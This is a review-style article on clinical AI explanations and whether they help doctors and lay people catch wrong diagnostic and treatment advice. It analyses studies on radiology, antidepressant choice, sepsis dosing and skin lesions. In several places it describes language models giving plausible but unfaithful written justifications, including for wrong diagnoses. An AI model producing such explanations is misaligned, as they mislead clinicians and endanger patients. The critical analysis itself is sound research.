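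The comparison with the list of five better supports the claim about catching errors. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it anyway in 63.3% to 80.0% of readings, at least twice as often as with the other formats. This fits poorly with the idea that explanations should match clinical reasoning, because doctors are trained to use differential diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. In the case of the woman with the eye melanoma, the correct diagnosis was not on the list. Making her own differential diagnosis protects a doctor from settling on an answer too early because she has to think of the alternatives herself, which a ready-made list doesn't require.

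### Trees, tables and highlighted text

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for conversational AI to present its reasons: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and a text with the key evidence highlighted. Twenty-two general practitioners in China diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, choosing from three options each time. In half of the blocks, the researchers made the AI less reliable by including more wrong diagnoses.

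The layout made no significant difference to accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% to 97.3%. Even with the less reliable AI, the doctors were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% with the better one. They had up to 90 seconds with each patient's file before the AI's opinion appeared, and they evidently needed little help. Because nearly all their answers were right, the experiment cannot show which layout helps doctors notice errors, and Chu and colleagues advise caution about the result. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation.

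Trust and time varied more. Average trust fell from 4.66 with the reliable AI to 2.72 with the unreliable one, so the doctors noticed the errors. They also took longer with the unreliable AI, at 102 seconds per patient instead of 88. With the decision tree, the fastest layout when the AI was reliable, the time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. With highlighted text, it rose only from 87 to 96 seconds. Chu and colleagues think the extra time may reflect checking. If so, these doctors differed from Prinster and colleagues' physicians, who spent no longer on wrong advice. The difference makes sense if these doctors already had a diagnosis in mind and the AI contradicted it.

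Doctors trusted highlighted text the most. It was also the most popular layout, chosen by 8 of the 22 doctors, partly because it was familiar from other conversational AI. The decision tree took the least mental effort to use. Neither result shows that the layout helps doctors recognise wrong advice.

### Why written reasoning and heatmaps may differ

With a heatmap, the clinician has to guess what the model found in a region and why it matters, whereas written reasoning can be read for both. A sentence such as "the eye had been blind for several years, which suggests an old disease of the eye" contains a fact she can check in the patient's history and an inference she can accept or dispute. It may also remind her of a disease she had not considered. This could explain why the chain of thought made radiologists somewhat more willing to accept correct advice, since a reminder can help them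 reach the correct diagnosis even if they can't judge the model.

The same completeness makes text riskier when the advice is wrong. The biased model's heatmaps looked odd because they showed what the model responded to, which was bone. A language model will usually justify a wrong diagnosis in ordinary clinical language. Spitzer and colleagues note that its explanations can be unfaithful, in which case they do little to help anyone verify its reasoning. If GPT-4 had used age as a shortcut for pneumonia, its explanation could still have described a shadow in the lung without mentioning age.

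No experiment here gave the same clinicians the same wrong diagnosis with a heatmap, with written reasoning and with neither, so we cannot use the results to rank the formats. Jabbour and colleagues tested general hospital staff on radiographs with a model built to mislead, whereas Spitzer and colleagues tested radiologists with mistakes that GPT-4 happened to make. The radiologists could rely more on their own skill, and they rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses when they were given almost no explanation.

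The errors a clinician can find may depend on what the explanation lets her compare. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about three kinds of explanation for cancer staging, which combines the size of the tumour with its spread to lymph nodes and other organs. The radiologists used one kind to verify individual lesions and find mistakes about them, but it did not let them evaluate how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage. The kind that most closely resembled clinical reasoning explained more, required more mental effort and produced the strongest trust.

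## Experiments on treatment recommendations and risk estimates

A better scan can show whether a radiologist or a program is right about a broken rib, but most disagreements about treatment cannot be settled by a further test. Suppose the man with pneumonia develops sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and his blood pressure falls. The doctor can give him fluid through a drip, a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels), or both. If she gives only fluid, nobody can find out whether he would have done better on the vasopressor, whether he recovers or dies.

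Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues point out in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) that treatment also consists of a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. Treating depression involves a similar series of decisions over a longer period. According to the systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), doctors still choose antidepressants mostly by trial and error, and only about 42% to 53% of patients respond.

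Risk estimates are also hard to judge, because they can only be tested on a group of patients. If the software gives the man a 25% risk of needing intensive care and he does need it, the estimate was not necessarily wrong. If the estimates are accurate, about 25 of every 100 patients given a 25% risk should need intensive care.

Researchers therefore need a substitute for the right answer. Some ask a panel of experts and count advice as correct if it matches the panel's choice, although this penalises clinicians for following advice better than the panel's. Others write advice so extreme that most specialists would call it dangerous. This shows whether clinicians catch gross errors but reveals little about whether they catch subtle ones. Researchers can also ignore correctness and measure only how far the advice changes the clinician's choice.

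### Right and wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked a panel of five specialists in psychiatric drugs to score 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients. A best choice scored 1, a fair one 0.5 and a worst one 0. The researchers took the most common score for each drug. They then asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose a drug in 17 scenarios based on these patients.

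Five of the scenarios came without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with an incorrect one. One incorrect recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure, although guidelines prefer other drugs for such patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and attributed each to a different model, so that clinicians would not form a general view of the software's accuracy.

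The recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. A placebo explanation said only that recommendations were "based on patients' ICD-9 codes", the standard codes for diagnoses. It was included to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. A feature-based explanation named four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. A heuristic-based explanation gave rules of thumb from two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

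| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice. Correct advice raised the average to 0.384, a difference that could easily be chance. Incorrect advice lowered it to 0.299, which is unlikely to be chance. Correct advice moved clinicians about 4% of the way from their unaided score to a perfect 1, while incorrect advice moved them about 16% of the way to 0. Their overall score with advice was 0.356, almost the same as without it. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

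None of the explanations protected clinicians from the incorrect advice. Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that clinicians scored significantly lower with incorrect advice and a feature-based explanation (0.262) than with no advice (0.357). But most of that drop also occurred when the incorrect advice had no explanation (0.298). Comparing 0.262 with 0.298 is a fairer test of the explanation's effect, and that difference was not significant. Scores fell least with heuristic-based explanations, but this too could be chance, since each clinician saw only one incorrect recommendation with each type of explanation.

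The answer key is also questionable. The unaided score of 0.357 is below the 0.5 for a fair choice, which is surprisingly low for a group of mostly psychiatrists. Either experienced prescribers often choose poorly, or the panel, all from the north-eastern United States, had preferences that many colleagues do not share. The researchers reduced this problem by taking their correct and incorrect advice from opposite ends of the panel's scale.

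### How far explained advice changes a prescription

Research on sepsis treatment often uses the AI Clinician, a program that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divides intensive care records into four-hour blocks and sorts the blocks into 750 groups, called states, with similar measurements. For each state it compares 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The program uses reinforcement learning, with a reward if the patient survives and a penalty if the patient dies. It estimates each action's value, which is the average final reward if the doctor takes that action now and follows the program's recommendations afterwards. It then recommends the action with the highest value.

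Developers estimate how well such a program would perform by averaging the outcomes of past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors happened to act as the program would have. They cannot count how often the program is right because, as Sivaraman and colleagues explain, past records do not show what would have happened if doctors had followed its advice. Critics have questioned these estimates, partly because the program's advice often differs from what bedside clinicians think best.

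In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested how the AI Clinician program influences doctors. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical record. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the doses the AI Clinician recommended, or the recommended doses with an explanation.

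The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for his state. This showed the doctor why the program had grouped him with certain earlier patients, but not why patients in that group should receive a particular dose.

In the study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's recommended doses prescribed fluid at rates that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the patient's record. When doctors also saw an explanation, the average difference was 85 ml an hour. For vasopressor, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore had no measurable additional influence, whereas Hur and colleagues found that explanations made surgeons and physicians follow advice about blood products more closely. However, Nagendran and colleagues counted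 differences in either direction, so a doctor who moved away from the recommended dose also added to the average.

Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than usual and less when it was lower. One possible reason is that some doctors accept advice to give more treatment while others resist it. A hospital that used such a program to standardise care might therefore succeed only for some patients.

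Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. Some commented that the listed measurements seemed physiologically implausible. Nagendran and colleagues see a paradox, because such a program is valuable partly for finding patterns that doctors miss, but explanations based on unfamiliar patterns are unlikely to persuade them.

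### Dangerous advice at a simulated bedside

The same group then tested whether doctors reject dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 doctors in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation on a large screen and could change the prescription.

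The researchers had written four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones for each doctor. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor in a patient with leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. Finally, the doctors said whether they would stop the software if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a gap of 54 percentage points. The abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes cases in which doctors asked for a senior or second opinion. The gap is much wider than in the first melanoma study, but the doses were extreme. Doctors in a pilot agreed with the researchers' safety ratings 93% of the time.

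It is less clear whether the explanations contributed to this success. The screen showed four of them: a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the program. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Eye tracking is useful here because, as *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues, ratings and final decisions don't show whether people went back to the evidence.

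Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. They also didn't look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin when the advice was unsafe. They probably recognised most of the dangerous doses from the numbers alone, which were too high or too low.

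Nagendran and colleagues describe how an explanation is supposed to protect a doctor from unsafe advice. The doctor reads the explanation, notices a flaw or finds nothing to justify an unusual dose, and rejects the advice. The paper cites an experiment in which non-clinicians followed advice more closely when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. People who are reassured by the mere presence of an explanation will not notice its flaws.

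The simulation was a weak test of this process, however. The researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the explanations could not indicate which version a doctor was seeing. They could help a doctor only if she noticed that they failed to support the dose. All the advice came with explanations, so nobody knows whether doctors would have stopped more or less than 83% of the unsafe advice without them. The researchers also acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a moderate difference in attention to the explanations.

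The advice may have influenced doctors even when they would have stopped the software. Their vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Some of this change came from doctors who accepted the advice, and the doctors it influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before the doctors saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. Asking a colleague is often the best response for a doctor who suspects an error but is not sure of the right dose, but a count of accepted and rejected advice leaves it out.

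Colleagues can also lead doctors to accept unsafe advice. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's decision. Two doctors who had intended to stop the unsafe advice allowed it.

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that "unsafe" is a debatable label when nobody knows the best dose. A program that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend something most doctors would not do. The doctor then has to judge whether the recommendation is better or harmful, a problem the researchers call the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

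### Accepting part of a recommendation

Sivaraman and colleagues studied decisions in which neither the doctor nor the program was clearly right. They trained a version of the AI Clinician on data from 18,143 patients, then asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how they would treat four real patients from the records. The researchers chose moments when the program's recommendation differed from what doctors most often did for similar patients.

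All participants saw the displays in the same order. They treated the first patient without AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, the recommendation came with a SHAP chart of five measurements. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had chosen each. They then decided whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the fluid and the vasopressor.

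Clinicians made the same choice as the program about 42% of the time with each display. But they also made the same choice 33% of the time when they had not seen its recommendation. Judging by these rates, the program had little influence and the explanations had none. The recordings of what clinicians said gave a more complicated picture, which the researchers sorted into four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to recommendations |
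|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted parts of some recommendations |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

The 12 negotiators made 36 decisions with the program's help. In 14 of these, they accepted its advice on either fluid or the vasopressor, but not both. One clinician agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. Another had no objection to the vasopressor but would have given fluid first and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A third agreed with the general plan and was glad to use the program's recommendation for the exact amount of fluid.

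An acceptance rate would count the clinician who postponed the vasopressor as rejecting that part of the advice, although he largely agreed with it. It would also count someone who ignored the program as accepting its advice if they happened to make the same choice. One participant compared a recommended dose of 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her", yet a clinician who gave a litre would match that recommendation because the researchers recorded only the direction of each change.

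Acceptance rates also don't show whether a recommendation made clinicians doubt their decisions. One clinician in the "ignore" group said that the recommendation had made her think harder about a vasopressor, though she still gave fluid. Across the study, clinicians agreed with the choice of a majority of senior doctors 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. When they departed from that choice with AI, they fully matched the program in only 6 of 36 decisions. The program may have made clinicians doubt their own judgment without persuading them to follow its recommendations, although the fall in agreement was not statistically significant.

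The recordings also show clinicians judging explanations by whether they matched their own reasoning. One expected the advice to depend on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but the chart highlighted urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove. She put effort into guessing the connection. Another could not see why a low urea level would favour fluid over a vasopressor and decided not to follow the advice.

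That clinician's question was sensible, but the chart showed only why the program had placed the patient in a particular state, as in the 2023 experiment on prescribing. The treatment recommendation depended on the outcomes of other patients in that state, which the chart did not show. So the lack of an obvious link between urea and fluid was not evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

The chart of alternative treatments came closer to answering the question because it let clinicians compare the estimated values of different treatments. It led one clinician to give fluid instead of a vasopressor, partly because it showed that few doctors had chosen the vasopressor. Others objected to being influenced by doctors' past choices. "I'm highly suspect of what other people do," said one, and some worried that novices would copy common mistakes.

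Eight clinicians expected the program to follow the treatment guidelines, which recommend fluid first and then a vasopressor if the blood pressure stays low. "We never jump straight to vasopressors," one said. Sivaraman and colleagues note some evidence for giving vasopressors early, so the program's advice to do so may have been good. Clinicians could see that this advice conflicted with their training, but the explanations gave them no way to decide which was right.

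The researchers consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians weighed several options and overrode advice for reasons specific to the patient. This is a reasonable view of how they decided, but it does not show that their decisions were better. The program estimates the value of each combination of fluid and vasopressor, so a clinician who accepts only the vasopressor advice is choosing a different combination, which may have a lower estimated value than either the program's plan or her own.

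### When trust and behaviour differ

On a seven-point scale, clinicians in the same study rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone, but they agreed with it no more often. Everyone saw the chart after the plain recommendation, so the higher rating may be partly due to growing familiarity.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found the reverse, that explanations affected behaviour but not stated trust. Their 28 participants, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors, estimated a patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw a program's prediction and then gave a second estimate. Each participant did this for one patient with the prediction alone and for another with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses behind the prediction,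 showed which diagnoses would have changed it if the patient had had them, and summarised both in words.

The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). At a weight of 0.31, someone who first estimated a 40% chance of a heart attack and was then told to expect one would raise the estimate to about 59%. But stated trust did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.88), nor did the change in participants' confidence (p = 0.87). Many participants were dissatisfied with the explanation. One doctor said it put too much information on the screen and turned the decision into a "lengthy and arduous process".

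The program was right about every patient in the experiment, so the results cannot show whether explanations would also have increased the influence of wrong predictions. The prediction was a simple yes, which the researchers treated as an estimate of 100%. Raising their own estimates to 100% would make sense for doctors only if the program were never wrong. One doctor reasonably asked for a numerical estimate of the risk.

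The researchers also ignored the direction of the change when they calculated the weight of advice. A participant who lowered an estimate from 40% to 30% after a prediction of a heart attack would score 10/60, or 0.17, despite moving away from the advice. Readers cannot tell from the medians how often this happened.

Trust and use also didn't match in the antidepressant study. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. But clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more useful. Jacobs and colleagues also found that clinicians were about equally confident in their choices with correct advice (3.65 out of 5), incorrect advice (3.62) and no advice (3.67), although incorrect advice made their choices worse.

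A questionnaire can therefore miss an influence on decisions or suggest one that is not there. Ratings are still common outcomes in this research. *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) measures how much physicians say they trust an invented sepsis tool with or without explanations. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026), physicians rate their confidence in decision support and its effectiveness.

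### Small samples and simulated patients

Several of these experiments are too small to rule out useful effects. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded only 24 decisions with each display, so an agreement rate of 42% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 62%, and the experiment could miss a difference of more than 20 points between two displays. The result makes a very large effect of explanations on agreement unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The recordings are more informative because even a few clinicians who accept part of a recommendation show that acceptance rates can mislead, although they do not show that half of all clinicians negotiate.

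Participants' decisions may also depend on what researchers tell them about a system. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians decided whether to give a treatment after seeing an AI classification, but nobody told them whether the system had been tested. The researchers think participants probably assumed it was validated and free of errors, and may have followed it for that reason. Festor and colleagues, by contrast, told doctors that their system had succeeded on past records but had not yet been tested on new patients, which may have made the doctors more willing to stop the system.

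Clinicians working from written cases also cannot examine the patient, which is one of the best ways to check advice. Participants in the negotiation study had roughly the same information as the program, and 11 of the 24 said they would next want to examine the patient. In person, they could have raised his legs, which briefly returns more blood to the heart, or used ultrasound to judge whether he needed fluid. An examination can reveal information the model does not have, as the ambulance notes about salbutamol did. Even when clinicians can ask for more information, explanations may not affect whether they do. In the strep throat experiment, Gomez and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of support in how often clinicians requested a laboratory test after a negative result.

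Experiments with written cases may therefore underestimate how well clinicians can use an explanation when the patient is in front of them. But the doctors in Festor and colleagues' study had no time pressure and only one patient to think about at a time. A doctor on a busy ward could learn more from a real patient than those doctors could from a mannequin, but would have less time to do so.

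## How a clinician's experience changes the response

A clinician's experience can mean at least four things that don't always occur together, and each could change how the clinician uses an explanation. Experience may not always protect clinicians from bad advice, though a senior doctor on a busy ward might need less time than a new one to see that a recommendation is wrong.

### Four meanings of experience

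Knowledge of the task is the ability to do it well without the software. It gives a clinician her own answer to compare with the advice, and facts to check the explanation against. The doctor who knew that salbutamol raises lactate used such knowledge to find the fault in the 25% estimate. It helps most when a clinician and the software make mistakes on different patients, since she has no disagreement to alert her when both are wrong about the same patient.

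Doctors usually gain knowledge with experience, but mainly of the problems they see often. A family doctor with 25 years of experience may have seen fewer rare skin cancers than a dermatology trainee. Experience can also make doctors more confident, which may make them slower to give up their own answer whether or not the software is right.

Knowing how AI systems work and fail might have helped the hospital staff in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, who needed to understand that colour on a heatmap shows what influenced the output. But familiarity with AI might also lead clinicians to form a general attitude towards it. In Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment, the clinicians most familiar with machine learning rejected nearly all of the recommendations, although two thirds were correct by the expert panel's standard.

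Clinicians can also gain experience with one particular system. A doctor who has used the pneumonia program for two years, and has followed up her patients, may have noticed that it overestimates the risk after salbutamol. She would also have a rough idea of how often a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong estimate. A newcomer cannot know this rate, which is needed to apply Bayes' rule. Of the four kinds of experience, this one is probably the most likely to improve her judgment of single recommendations, at least until an update changes the software. Most experiments leave it out because participants cannot gain it from a dozen written cases without feedback.

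With any of the four, if a more experienced group accepts both right and wrong advice 20 percentage points less often, it is more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Lay people and a persuasive explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 members of the public, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians, groups with very different amounts of medical training. *Nature Medicine* published a version in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that version's main results for lay people as a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. The December 2025 preprint is much more detailed and gives these figures as 13.4 and 21.1 percentage points.

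Each lay participant judged 12 photographs, deciding whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's answer with a confidence figure, a heatmap, three similar photographs, or a short written explanation.

An image classifier made the diagnoses, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the visible reasons for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached it, so its explanations could be plausible but could match the classifier's reasons only by coincidence.

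Lay people were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% of the time with the AI. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so higher accuracy when the AI was right and lower accuracy when it was wrong both mean that more people agreed with it. The displays rank in the same order in both columns, and those that led people to accept more right advice also led them to accept more wrong advice. Written explanations had the largest effect on both.

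The last column looks favourable because the AI was right five times out of six. A written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points compared with the answer alone when the AI was right, and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, written explanations would raise average accuracy with any system that is right more than about 58% of the time, even though they misled people most often.

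The losses are larger than the gains, but this does not show that people gave in more easily to wrong advice, because only those who started with a different answer could switch to the AI's. If unaided accuracy was about 70% both on the photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong, 30 of every 100 people initially disagreed with right advice and 70 with wrong advice. With written explanations, about 44% of those who disagreed with right advice switched to it, and about 30% of those who disagreed with wrong advice did. With the answer alone, the figures were about 28% and 21%. On this estimate, lay people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and written explanations raised both switching rates by roughly half. However, the photographs that misled the AI were probably harder for people too, in which case they gave in to wrong advice more often than the estimate suggests.

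The evidence against written explanations in particular is moderate. They led to a larger loss on wrong advice than the answer alone did, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.108). They also led to a larger gain on right advice, and the two differences together are less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.032).

Three dermatologists also rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people still gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar photographs, and about 11 more than from heatmaps. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report from MIT's news office, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

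An explanation for a wrong diagnosis can pass a beginner's check. In one example, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Before the experiment, participants had read a tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, which include asymmetry and uneven borders, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to use the same checklist. Its explanations therefore agreed closely with the little that participants knew. Participants could confirm the irregular shape by looking at the photograph, but they would need to know more than the checklist to realise that some harmless moles are irregular too. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations seldom cited signs that were absent, but often relied on ambiguous ones.

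### Physicians and a harder task

The physicians had been in practice for an average of six years. They also saw 12 photographs each, but had to name the disease by typing up to three diagnoses, with help from a list of 445. They had no patient history and could not examine the patients. The main analysis covers four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The AI's balanced accuracy on these four was only 48% in testing, but the researchers selected photographs so that it would be right about 79% of the time.

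Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three was right in 16.1%. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points. The estimates for each display, adjusted for the physicians' characteristics, were as follows:

| Display | Gain in first diagnosis | Gain in any of three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heatmap | +21.6 points | +48.8 points |
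| Similar photographs | +21.0 points | +43.8 points |
| Written explanation | +17.7 points | +36.9 points |

Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the AI's answer and no explanation, which is true of the first diagnosis, but they did best with heatmaps when any of the three diagnoses counts. The answer alone beat the written explanation by 8.1 points, with a wide confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the answer alone to 4.4 in favour of the explanation. The results therefore do not establish a ranking of the conditions. They do show that the physicians benefited greatly from the answer itself, but they give no good evidence that any explanation increased that benefit.

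When the AI was wrong, no display changed the physicians' accuracy by more than 2.1 points, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors and describe expertise as a "cognitive firewall".

The accuracy figures cannot support this, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If they were right in 11.5% of the cases the AI got wrong, wrong advice could lower their accuracy in those cases by at most 11.5 points, even if they copied every mistake. Accuracy also doesn't measure switches from one wrong diagnosis to another, which were possible because the list of diagnoses was open. A physician who first types "psoriasis" and then changes her answer to match the AI's mistaken "Lyme disease" is wrong both times, so her accuracy stays the same even though the AI misled her.

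When the AI's advice was wrong, lay people with written explanations lost 21.1 of their 69.7 points of accuracy, or about 30%. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points. The physician experiment was too small to detect a fall of that size. When the AI was wrong, its estimate of the effect of written explanations, compared with the answer alone, ranges from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. Counting how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a much better test of their resistance to wrong advice.

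The physicians also seemed cautious when the AI was right. With the AI, their first diagnosis was correct in about 33% of cases. If their accuracy stayed near 11.5% in the cases the AI got wrong, they put its correct diagnosis first in only about 39% of the cases it got right. They included that diagnosis among their three in about 71%. Many physicians apparently treated the AI's answer as one more possibility and kept their own first. This is a reasonable way to use advice of unknown quality and would limit the harm from wrong answers, but it also meant that they often ranked correct answers lower or left them out.

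The physicians' confidence rose significantly with written explanations (3.5 points) and heatmaps (2.8 points), but not with the answer alone, although the answer alone improved their first diagnosis at least as much. However, their confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without the AI (0.08). Among lay people, written explanations weakened this match when the AI was wrong.

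Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model and therefore thought harder. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Its size and p-value imply about 26 data points, which suggests one for each physician in the group. If so, the correlation shows that better diagnosticians were more confident than weaker ones, but not that any individual physician felt more confident about the cases she got right. She would need that second pattern to know when to doubt the advice.

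### Medical students as a fairer comparison

Lay people chose between two answers, while physicians named one disease out of hundreds, so the two groups differed in task as well as expertise. Comparing the physicians with the medical students, who did the same task, comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Xu and colleagues found that the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

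Participants counted as "deferential" if all their correct answers came from cases the AI also got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who described themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease (2.2 to 12.4).

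Deference to the AI was less regularly associated with years in practice. Compared with participants who had one to three years' experience, the proportion who deferred was 4.0 percentage points lower among those with 5 to 10 years, 16.4 points lower among those with 10 to 20, and 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20. The first and third differences could easily be due to chance. This pattern does not match Columbia DBMI's statement that resistance to the AI's errors "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Some participants may also have described themselves incorrectly, since the physicians' data include an age group under 18. Knowledge of skin disease is therefore a better-supported explanation for the difference than years in practice.

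A more serious problem is that the definition of "deferential" also includes people who ignore the AI but are bad at the task. Suppose a physician never looks at the AI's answer and is right 11.5% of the time. On two cases that the AI gets wrong, she has a 0.885 × 0.885, or 78%, chance of being wrong both times. If she gets any other case right, she will probably then count as deferential. A student who also ignores the AI and is right 8% of the time has an 85% chance of missing both. The 7-point difference between them is about as large as the one Xu and colleagues found, although neither deferred to the AI. Adjusting for self-rated knowledge of skin disease removes some of this problem, but people don't always rate their own knowledge accurately.

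The same definition affects another of the study's main findings, that the people who defer most perform worst alone. Deferential lay participants began with an accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. The gap among physicians was 19.4 points. Some gap would appear even if everyone ignored the AI, because participants avoid being labelled deferential by solving a case that the AI got wrong, which is easier for people who are good at the task. People who struggle with a task plausibly also rely more on advice, and they would often be right to do so.

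A short reasoning test provides evidence that depends less on diagnostic skill. It has three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, people work out how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. Among physicians and students together, each additional point on the test was associated with a deferential proportion 4.4 percentage points lower (p < 0.001). People who question their own first thought may also be more willing to question the software's recommendation, and nothing suggests that this habit depends on years in practice.

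### Seeing the advice before or after a first judgment

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In the "human-first" arrangement, participants gave a diagnosis, then saw the advice and could change their minds. In the "AI-first" arrangement, they saw the advice with the photograph and gave a diagnosis, then reconsidered it once the advice had disappeared.

Seeing the advice first made no clear difference to final accuracy. The two orders differed by 0.5 points among lay people (interval −1.7 to 2.6) and by 2.0 points among physicians (−9.1 to 5.0). But more participants were deferential when they saw the advice first. The proportion rose by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, though this was not significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, with written explanations.

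This last figure has attracted attention because it suggests that experienced doctors lose their resistance if they see a fluent explanation first. However, the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of display and order, with an average of 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. According to the preprint's abstract, showing the advice first also led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but the reported evidence for this is mainly the deferential proportion, so the claim is subject to all the weaknesses of that measure.

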